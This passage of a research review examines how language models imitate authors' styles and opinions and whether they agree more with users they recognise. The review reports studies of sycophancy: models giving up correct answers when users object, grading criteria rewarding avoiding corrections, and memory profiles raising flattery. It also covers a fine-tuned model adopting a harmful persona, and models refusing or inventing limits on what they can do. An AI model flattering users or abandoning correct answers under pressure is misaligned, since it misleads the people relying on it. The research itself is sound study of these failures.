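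Another method is to turn each text into a list of numbers, such as how often it uses "the" and "but", and compute the distance between the lists. In newer versions, a neural network learns which features to use. Topic matters less here, but a model can score well by copying. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers with unusually consistent styles, and asked for a new review by each customer about a different kind of product. An imitation passed if it was as close to the samples as real reviews by one person usually are to each other.

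Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5% of the time, and no other model did better than 1.5%. Gemini's lead came largely from reusing the customers' own sentences. The 200 reviews it wrote from the simpler instructions contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly, and it still produced 690 when the instructions forbade copying. When Gupta and Ishihara compared the customers' own reviews with each other, they found 58 matching sentences.

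Human readers can notice things that such programs miss, such as whether a joke is the kind the author would make, but they don't always agree. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed readers pairs of imitations, one by a person and one by a model, without saying which was which. Some of the readers were writers from leading US creative writing programs. They agreed fairly well about which imitation was closer to the author's style, with a score of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score among other college graduates was only 0.10. One untrained reader's opinion of an imitation is therefore weak evidence of how close it is to the author's style, though an author's fans might judge better than these graduates did.

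### Imitating ordinary people

Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, compared four ways of getting a model to write as one of 50 bloggers from around 2000. The model received a neutral summary of a post along with one of the following:

- nothing about the blogger;
- five of the blogger's posts;
- a written profile of the blogger's style, with no posts;
- some of the blogger's posts, posts by three other people whose styles it should avoid, and statistics such as average sentence length.

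A neural network then scored how similar the imitations were to the blogger's real posts. Real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626. Imitations from the four methods scored between 0.484 and 0.508, so they resembled the blogger's posts less than a random other blogger's posts did. Providing five real posts raised the score by 0.024 over providing nothing.

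Sawant also compared the generated posts with each other. Two posts imitating the same blogger were more similar than two posts imitating different bloggers about 92% of the time. So the model did adjust its writing to each blogger's samples, but it still wrote mostly in its own style. In one case, a blogger had introduced a list of links to year-old posts as a journey inside their mind. The model, working from the style profile, opened with "Cheers!!!" and then reflected on how much growth can happen in a short time.

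The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The network was trained on Reddit posts and not on any text by language models, and the bloggers weren't writing from summaries. The models were also fairly small. But Gupta and Ishihara found much the same with larger models and product reviews. For every model except Gemini, the average imitation was at least as far from the customer's samples as a typical review by somebody else.

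Sawant also had a language model list five traits of each blogger's style and check the imitations for them. Imitations based on the written profile showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43%. The imitations scored higher because they exaggerated the habits on the checklist. Both the profile and the checklist came from language models looking for striking habits. An author shown such a caricature could find, as Alexander did, that it has all the quirks and little else. Scores from the different measures were almost unrelated in this study, with correlations below 0.07, so a good score on one is very little evidence of a good score on another.

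Models imitate some kinds of writing better than others. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the classifier accepted 50% to 66% of imitated forum posts but only 17% to 21% of imitated blog posts. Results with ten samples were about the same as with two.

### Imitating acclaimed authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. They paid 28 trained writers to imitate these authors in passages of up to 450 words, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. The instructions included 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen in the passage.

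Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, training it further on the author's complete works except the passages to be imitated. The table shows how often readers chose the model's passage over the human one. The percentages for prompted models follow from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
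| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Other graduates | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| Other graduates | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

With prompting alone, the models clearly lost among the readers who agreed with each other, but fine-tuning reversed the result. The prompted models lost even though they had 20 excerpts to work from and critics, students and fans have written about many of these authors for decades.

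The assistant's own habits were part of the problem. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for some of the trained writers' dislike of detectable passages before fine-tuning, and for almost none afterward. This fits the suspicion that post-training hides an ability to imitate that the model already has. But fine-tuning also trained the model on the author's complete works again, so it may have taught the model the style rather than uncovered an existing ability.

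People who use an ordinary chatbot, as Dawkins did, don't get a version fine-tuned on their books, so the prompted models are the better guide to what they would see, although those models are about two years old. The newest models in any of these imitation experiments date from late 2025, and models released since then may imitate authors better.

### Whether more training text makes a better imitation

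Nobody seems to have varied how much of an author's writing goes into pretraining and measured how well the model imitates that author. Wang and colleagues say that public figures are easier to imitate because so much of their text is online, but they tested only ordinary people. Their results can't be compared directly with those for acclaimed authors, because the judges, instructions and models all differed. The 20 excerpts also make it hard to tell how much pretraining contributes, because a model given 20 passages by Atwood can imitate those, whatever it retained from pretraining.

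Hicke and Mimno found that a model recognized novelists more often when they were famous. But recognizing a style is easier than writing in it, and most people who can identify a Hemingway parody couldn't write a good one.

Giving the model only the author's name would be more informative. Jenny List tried this in 2025, after writing thousands of articles for the technology site Hackaday over nearly a decade. In *ChatGPT & Me. ChatGPT Is Me!*, she describes asking ChatGPT for 200 words in her voice about a Soviet spacecraft that was about to fall back to Earth, a story she had already covered. The result had her casual tone and wordiness, and was less terse than the version ChatGPT wrote in a colleague's voice. But it got her sentences and very British punctuation wrong, and used far more figures than she would. Her own article had ended by speculating about who would own the wreck, and the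 imitation included no such comment. Unless it looked up her articles first, ChatGPT had apparently retained something of her style, but thousands of articles had not been enough for a convincing copy.

Fine-tuning studies offer some evidence on whether having more of an author's text improves imitation. *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2024) found that models trained on 5% or 35% of an author's text imitated the author much worse than models trained on all of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues, however, found no relation between the size of an author's complete works and how often readers preferred the model's passage. Judging by the training costs they report, the works ranged from roughly one million to eleven million tokens. Both results could be true if imitation improves with more text up to a point and then levels off. A columnist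 with two million words online might then be no easier to imitate than one with a million. Pretraining may work differently, because the author's text is scattered among trillions of other tokens.

Famous authors may also be easier to imitate because their writing is more consistent, whatever their share of the training data. Gupta and Ishihara found that models best imitated customers whose own reviews were most alike, while an unusual style made no reliable difference. Someone who has written a weekly column for 20 years, at the same length and for the same editors, probably writes more consistently than someone who posts irregularly. The columnist would then be easier to imitate even from samples that weren't in any model's training data.

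The claim that models better imitate authors who are overrepresented in their training data is plausible but untested. To test it directly, researchers could train several copies of a small model on the same collection of text, varying only how many of one columnist's articles it includes. They would then ask each copy to write in her style, giving it only her name, and check the results for copied sentences.

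### Where the assistant's own prose comes from

Authors who want a chatbot's opinion of a draft rarely ask it to imitate them, so they get its default prose. If that prose resembled the writing of the authors with the most text in the training data, those authors might recognize their own style in it.

For fiction, there is good evidence against this. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts as plain as "Write a story." More than half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter included somebody called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and "Elara", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

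Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source. The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its OLMo 3 models, so they could count the words at each stage. The name "Elias" appeared this often per million words:

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| The generated stories | 2,428 |
| 2,700 novels published from 2007 to 2021 | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |

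When asked for a story, models favor a name that is hundreds of times rarer in both published novels and web fiction. If the most represented authors set the default, the models should use names and places common in those authors' books, and write about wizards and detectives far more often than about clockmakers. Even the post-training data is full of fan fiction about popular cartoons and video games, which the models don't write unless asked.

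The stock words were most common in the data from the later stages of post-training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories that OLMo 3 learned to imitate directly, 8.0% of those in its preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This suggests that the words reflect preferences rather than authors' styles. But even in the later data they are far too rare to explain why they are so common in the model's own stories. Hamilton and Mimno leave the cause open, but speculate that training to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters pushes models toward the safest stories they have seen.

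*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a Llama base model with its post-trained version and finds that human evaluators favor the words the post-trained version uses more often. Ratings from people like them are therefore a likely source of the overuse. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on the same openings, and argues that post-training makes their output less like the human text used in pretraining.

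Names and settings are only part of a voice, and a request for an essay may bring out different habits than a request for a story. A chatbot could also repeat McKenzie's own advice to him without his jokes. Still, these findings make it unlikely that an assistant's default prose sounds familiar to a public figure because the assistant learned to write from that person.

### Matching the user without being asked

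The resemblance could also develop during the conversation, if chatbots pick up their users' words as people do. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For a feature such as a particular noun, the score is

$$P(\text{reply has it} \mid \text{message has it}) - P(\text{reply has it}).$$

Suppose 10% of all replies contain the word "film", but 54% of replies to messages containing "film" do. The score is then 0.44. Blevins averaged such scores over 100 common nouns, and over classes of function words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions. For comparison, she computed the same scores for conversations between people. The English results were:

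| Who is replying | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People in technical support chats | 0.10 | 0.02 |

ChatGPT matched its users' nouns about three times as strongly as they matched its nouns, and their function words about twice as strongly. It also matched its users more than they matched it in all seven other languages Blevins tested.

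Much of the large figure for nouns must come from the topic, since someone who asks about a film will get a reply about a film, even though Blevins chose English nouns that have synonyms. Function words are a better sign of style, and for them the effect is about seven percentage points. That is twice the human rate but probably too small for most users to notice in a single reply. Negative words such as "not" were an exception, with a score of 0.213. The conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old.

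Users also adjusted to ChatGPT, about as much as people adjust to each other. An author who notices after two days that the chatbot's phrasing has become oddly familiar may have started to write somewhat more like the chatbot.

*LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) reports a similar pattern in grammar. In the study, copies of GPT-4o with different assigned ways of speaking talked to each other about what makes a good day. For a grammatical construction of average frequency, the odds that the other speaker had used it earlier were about 22% higher in the same conversation than in an unrelated one, compared with about 26% higher in recorded phone calls between people. The two copies gradually grew more alike, whereas Blevins found no consistent increase from turn to turn in how strongly ChatGPT matched its users. These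 findings are compatible because a chatbot that adjusts by the same small amount in every reply can still end up closer to its user.

This matching seems to come from pretraining. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 open models take over one speaker's part in film scripts, radio interviews and dialogues written by people. Base models generally matched the other speaker more than post-trained models did, and often more than the real speaker had. Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models learn to keep a text consistent because so many documents have a single author. Post-training weakened most kinds of matching but made the models repeat more names from the previous turn.

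None of these experiments compared famous users with unknown ones, and the results can be explained without the model recognizing anyone. A model should imitate a retired teacher with a strong prose style as closely as it would imitate Dawkins. Researchers could look for an effect of recognition by adapting the test with Anna's views on school vouchers. They would check whether the model's replies show habits from her published writing that she hasn't shown in the chat, such as ending a column with a question.

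## How well models reproduce an author's opinions

A chatbot could agree with Anna about rent control even if it writes nothing like her. It could also explain her position perfectly while its own answers favored the other side. A model's ability to state what a named person would say therefore doesn't show whether its default opinions, the ones it gives to users it knows nothing about, lean toward those of the people most present in its training data. Such a lean could make a famous author feel agreed with even if the model never recognized them.

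### The Dennett model

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to reproduce one thinker's views. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, about three million tokens. They asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as free will, God and consciousness, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Readers saw the five answers together and guessed which one Dennett had written, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

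| Readers | Number | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Paid online participants with a degree | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to score at least 80%. On two questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. When asked whether a robot could have beliefs, Dennett joked that the best way to make one was still to have a baby, and only 5 of the 25 experts picked that answer. Eleven picked one of the model's answers, which said that some existing robots have beliefs and fits Dennett's early work better. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he does regard chess computers as agents of a very limited kind.

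Other answers badly misrepresented Dennett's views. One expressed doubt that chimpanzees can suffer and compared treating animals humanely to treating a stone well. Another described consciousness as one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. Experts gave each an average rating of 1.2, on a scale where 1 means "not at all like what Dennett might say". Participants who didn't know his work rated the answer about consciousness 3.6 for how much it sounded like a real philosopher, so only people who know an author's views can catch this kind of error.

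The model wasn't simply reciting Dennett's texts. *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022) reports only five strings of seven or more words that matched the training texts, none with distinctive philosophical content. But the guessing game is an imperfect test of opinions. Experts did best, at 80% and 76%, on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, partly because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used their surnames. Because the model had extra training on Dennett's works, the result is also weak evidence of what an ordinary chatbot retains of a philosopher from pretraining.

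### What a model can do with only a name

A chatbot that recognizes a user has little information beyond the person's name and whatever it learned about them in training. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2026) tested roughly this situation using interviews with 1,000 public figures, including actors, musicians, athletes and scientists. GPT-4.1 answered questions from each person's most recent interviews, and three other AI models scored its answers against the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means some overlap with key information missing.

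For the 100 people in the main comparison, the three judges' scores averaged 2.69 when GPT-4.1 received only the person's name. Adding a Wikipedia profile raised the average only to 2.70, presumably because the model had already learned most of what the profile contained. With 100 of the person's earlier interview answers on related subjects, the average was 3.02. The model could therefore predict some of what these people would say from their names alone, but a good deal less than it could with their earlier answers.

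GPT-4.1's answers about motivations and values conflicted with the person's record less than 3.5% of the time, compared with roughly 16% to 23% for questions about demographics and social roles. A vague statement about the importance of hard work is much harder to contradict than a specific number of siblings, so this gap doesn't show that models know public figures' values better than their life stories. The main comparison also doesn't include answers that GPT-4.1 wrote as a generic actor or scientist, so we can't tell how much of its success came from knowing the individual.

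Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each person's interviews. The answers came closer to the person's personality, but the share that contradicted the person's record rose from 14.7% to 16.6%. A public figure might find such a model's manner familiar and still disagree with its answers.

### Opinions that are easy to guess

A model can predict many of a person's opinions without knowing much about that person. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B vote as each of 710 members of the parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. They gave the model the member's name, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group, along with anonymized speeches about the proposal. The model's training data ended before the first vote, so it couldn't have memorized the results.

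The model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Predicting a vote in favor every time would have scored 0.666. National party was the most useful detail, which suggests that much of the gain came from knowing the party line. The model did worst with groups at the far left and far right, and it almost never predicted abstentions. If this pattern holds for writers, models should be least reliable about those known for unusual opinions.

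In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a model answered 30 questions about science while simulating groups of physicists and philosophers of science. It received little more than each simulated person's field and career stage, yet the average answers differed from those of the real groups by only 8% to 9%. A philosopher whose views are typical of the field could therefore think a model has learned their particular opinions when it is only reproducing views common in the field.

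The largest study of individuals shows how much the easy guesses contribute. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 ordinary Americans from two-hour interviews. The original simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, with these results:

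| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Someone who knew nothing about these people could get 59.3% of the answers right, and the best of these simulations got 72.8%. People's own consistency is about 20 points above the 59.3% baseline, so the best simulation closed about two thirds of the gap. That reflects real knowledge of individuals, but less than a score of 72.8% suggests.

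The simulations also needed little text. The interviews averaged 6,491 words, and when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each one, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An unknown user can easily type that much about their life to a chatbot in an evening. Claude may have been able to guess many of Dawkins's opinions by the second day of their conversation even if it had learned nothing from his books.

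### Caricatures, averages and old opinions

Language models tend to exaggerate the people they simulate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared real posts by partisan social media users with posts that models wrote in their place. Some political hashtags appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in the models' posts. These users weren't famous, but a simulated Dawkins with the same fault would bring up religion in unrelated conversations.

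A simulated group also tends to be more uniform than the real one. When Claude had only demographic information, the standard deviation of the answers from Park and colleagues' simulated participants was 70% of that of the real answers. With the interviews and other survey answers, it was 87%. The simulated participants' attitudes were also too closely tied to their ideology. The average correlation was 0.57 with demographic information alone and 0.38 with the fuller information, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. Suppose Anna opposes rent control but wants the city to build far more public housing. A model given only the first opinion may predict standard free-market views on everything else, and so get her wrong on public housing, where she most differs from her allies.

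Models keep some of the assistant persona even when they play a role as combative as a judge's. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, had models question lawyers as particular justices of the US Supreme Court. Readers often found the questions realistic, but the models used a narrower range of question types than the real justices. In some tests, the lawyer broke the rules of courtroom conduct or suddenly argued for the other side, and one would expect a real justice to challenge either. Zhang and colleagues found that the simulated justices were still sycophantic. An author who debates a simulated rival might therefore win too easily.

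Finally, a model's information about a person can be out of date. In one answer, the Dennett model described his book *Freedom Evolves* as coming out next year, though it was published in 2003. The model was trained on texts written over several decades and had no reliable way to tell which statements were still current. Training data also end on some date, and a model can learn of later changes of mind only by searching the web. By November 2026, Dawkins had become less sure that Claude is conscious. A model trained on data up to that summer, including his essays from May and many replies to them, would probably still describe him as convinced.

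Old data can be enough to predict opinions on a new subject. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites work in which GPT-3, whose training texts ended in October 2019, reproduced partisan differences over COVID-19 policy in 84% of cases. The model could apparently extend older political divisions to a disease absent from its training texts. This works for people who stay with their side, but models have more trouble simulating how people change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), adding details of people's demographics and personality didn't consistently help.

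### A few details can evoke a whole person

Betley and others, whose model took on a 19th-century outlook after training on archaic bird names, also fine-tuned a model in 2025 on 90 facts that fit the life of Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and none was unique to him. The model still adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, expressing harmful attitudes on subjects the training examples did not cover.

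The 90 facts didn't include Hitler's ideology, so the model must have already learned it and linked it to the biographical details. This is the best evidence that a model can hold a person's tastes, life story and outlook as one connected persona. It also suggests that a model doesn't need a name to bring up the persona, so an author who mentions a hometown, an old job and a favorite composer in a chat may bring up their own.

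The experiment differs greatly from an author's ordinary conversation with a model. Very few people have had as much written about them as Hitler. The facts also appeared in the model's own answers, as the bird names did, whereas a user's message gives the model facts about someone other than itself. We also don't know how accurate such a persona would be for a less notorious figure, since a model could just as well have learned the popular caricature. Researchers could test this by using the biographies of living columnists, some with far more text online than others, and comparing the resulting opinions with ones the columnists had written down privately.

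### Where default opinions come from

Researchers usually study a model's default opinions by giving it a public opinion survey. Santurkar and others (2023) used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. For each question, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) explains, they computed the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's answers. For answers that come in order, this is

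$$W = \sum_k |F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{people}}(k)|,$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at or below option $k$. Suppose the options are agree, neutral and disagree. If the model's shares are 70%, 20% and 10% and people's are 40%, 20% and 40%, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Put another way, 30% of the model's answers would have to move two steps to match.

The models matched the opinions of some demographic groups better than others, according to the summary in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). Durmus and others later made a similar comparison across more than 60 countries. But these comparisons cover groups rather than individual authors. A model could match the opinions of well-educated liberals because they write more of the web, because companies hired people like them to rate its answers, or for both reasons.

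Kreutner and colleagues also had their models vote as a helpful assistant, without playing any politician. Llama 3.1 70B voted for all but 4 of the 47 proposals, which put it closest to the social democrats and the liberals. Kreutner and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a stronger left-leaning bias in models tuned with human feedback than in base models. The additional bias in the tuned models can't come from the writers in the pretraining data alone.

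Some of these opinions also change easily. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches about each proposal with invented ones taking the opposite side, Llama's votes in favor fell from 43 to 32, although the two Qwen models didn't change theirs. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models each question in three wordings. Every model reversed at least one stance, and Mistral reversed 11. A small influence from one columnist on the default would be hard to detect among changes like these.

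Ceron and others (2025) examined training data more directly. They sampled the data of OLMo 2, an open model, and used a program to label the documents' political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the prevailing stance in the data on a policy issue correlated strongly with the model's stance. Feng and others (2023) continued the training of two small models on partisan news and Reddit posts. The models' political leanings generally shifted in the expected direction, but mostly not far. If whole collections of partisan text shift a model only modestly, one columnist's archive should usually shift it much less.

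None of this work isolates a single author's influence. Suppose a model's default answers agree with Anna on 80 of 100 housing questions. They agree just as well with everyone who shares those 80 opinions, including economists she has never read and readers she has persuaded. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures whether models support or oppose the opinions in individual politicians' posts, which could be a starting point for a sharper test. Researchers could pair politicians from the same party who take up very different amounts of the training data, and look only at issues where the two disagree. If models sided with the better-documented politician over many such pairs, that would be evidence of an individual's influence. It still wouldn't show whether the influence came from the politician's own words or from those of other people who had adopted the politician's views.

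### Direct absorption or a phrase that spread

A model asked whether a chess program really wants to win might reply that it helps to take the intentional stance toward the program. Dennett coined this phrase for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. If Dennett, who died in 2024, had asked the question himself, he might have felt that he was talking to a former student.

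The model could have learned the framing from Dennett's books, or from philosophy courses, encyclopedia articles and papers on artificial intelligence, where the phrase is now common. Suppose an open collection has 50,000 documents containing the phrase. Dennett wrote 200 of them, another 30,000 mention him, and the remaining 19,800 use the phrase as ordinary vocabulary. A model trained without his 200 documents would almost certainly still use the phrase. A model trained only on the 19,800 probably would too, without being able to attribute it to him. Yet if Dennett had never coined the phrase, hardly any of the 50,000 documents would contain it. By that standard, his influence on the model is enormous, even though his own texts add almost nothing the model couldn't have learned elsewhere.

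Several observations would help to tell the two routes apart:

| What to check | Expected if the model learned it from Dennett's texts | Expected if the framing had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the idea | His own qualification that beliefs are real patterns in behavior | The common summary that beliefs are useful fictions |
| Examples | Minor ones that appear only in his writing | Ones that textbooks repeat |
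| Related opinions | A lean toward his less popular positions too | No such lean |
| Earlier models | Use of the phrase before other writers took it up | Use only after they did |
| Training without his texts | The model stops using the framing | The model continues to use it |

Only the last of these comes close to settling the question, and it requires training two otherwise identical models. The others can mislead, since a careful textbook will include Dennett's qualification and a model trained only on Dennett might still simplify his view. Checking earlier models is also useless for the intentional stance, because philosophers were discussing it decades before language models existed. That check would work better for a phrase an economist coined in 2025, since researchers could compare models trained before and after other people began to use it.

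## Whether models agree more with people they recognize

If a chatbot would agree with any housing columnist, Anna's presence in the training data doesn't explain why it agrees with her. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers have to measure how readily a model agrees with a stranger, then change only the user's apparent identity. Many have studied agreement with strangers, and some have varied the user's background or stored history. Zhong and colleagues seem to be the only ones to have used the names of real public figures.

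### The agreement every user gets

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly without a suggested answer. In sycophantic praise, it compliments the user, whether or not the claim is true. If someone tells a chatbot that 18 minus 12 is 5, it can correct the arithmetic and still call them brilliant. Opinions, such as those about rent control, have no right answer to compare with, so detecting sycophantic agreement with them takes something like the opposite-view test.

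The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. In post-training, raters pick the better of two replies to the same message. Developers train a reward model to predict those picks, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If raters pick the more agreeable reply slightly more often than not, the reward model learns to give agreement a higher score. The chatbot can then raise its score by agreeing in every conversation, including ones where a rater would have wanted an objection.

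In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues checked how strongly human raters favor agreement. They took three large collections of ratings and used a language model to score how much each reply agreed with the user's claims.

| Ratings | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
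| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters had a modest preference for agreeable replies, and much of it appeared where the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When someone made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Two companies could therefore end up with rather different chatbots just by hiring different raters.

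Companies also use language models to rate replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on criteria like these agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favored the opposite values, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected this effect, so the result is little evidence of how often companies produce it by accident.

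### Whether agreement begins in pretraining

The hypothesis attributes a famous author's experience to pretraining, so it matters whether base models already agree with people. Early results conflicted. Perez and others reported in 2022 that large pretrained models tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later models, trained to follow instructions, clearly agreed with the user.

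In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that the two camps measured different behaviors. They tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to finished assistants. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

Let $a$ be the answer the model prefers by itself and $x$ the one the sentence suggests. The model's lead is

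$$\text{lead} = \ln p(a) - \ln p(x),$$

and the push is the lead without the sentence minus the lead with it. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and B a probability of 10%, so its lead is about 2.08. After the user suggests B, the probabilities are 60% and 30%. The lead has fallen to 0.69, which is a push of 1.39, but the model still gives the correct answer. If it had started at 50% and 30%, with a lead of only 0.51, the same push would have put B ahead.

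Most studies count only changed answers, which mixes how strongly the user's opinion influences the model with how large a lead its original answer had. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times as large. A finished assistant may therefore change its answer less often than its base model did, even though the user's opinion influences it just as strongly.

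Every base model shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources and often widened the differences between them. But part of the shift had nothing to do with trust, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, produced at least half as large a shift as the professor's statement.

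When the user responded to an answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. The finished assistants usually gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most sure of. If the user instead named another answer, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on only 12% to 52%.

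These were mostly small models with seven or eight billion parameters, and they answered with a single letter without reasoning first. If larger chatbots work the same way, pretraining teaches a model to weigh a claim by who makes it, and a recognized expert's claim might count for more, as the professor's did. Giving in to objections comes from post-training and doesn't require the model to know who is objecting. Dawkins's two days of conversation offered many more chances for the model to give in than a single question would.

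### Cues in the user's wording

A model that can't name a user may still be able to guess what kind of person they are. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real chatbot conversations with 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were recorded. They asked Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B the same set of questions after each conversation and compared each model's answers across conversations. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

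The answers still depended on the user's demographics. In some of these areas, both models' probability of saying yes differed by a statistically significant amount between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions. These differences can be too small to change the answer a user sees. On the politically charged facts, the models' answers leaned more conservative after conversations with older people and more liberal after conversations with women. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400.

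In the same way, a model could side with Anna because she writes like an older homeowner, without recognizing her. The study is weaker evidence for this than its title suggests. The researchers who collected the conversations had asked people in many of them to discuss their values or a controversial subject, so the models may have been following opinions that users had already given. Some users may also have stated their age or gender. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for the type of conversation, but not for what people said in it.

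Personal details don't always make a model more accommodating. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added such details to factual questions and found that they could change the accuracy of the answers. Sometimes the model refused to answer, invented limits on what it could do, or became confused about its role.

### Stored conversations and profiles

A chatbot with a memory has more information about its user than the wording of a question can provide. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered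 with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that a model had written from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
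| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

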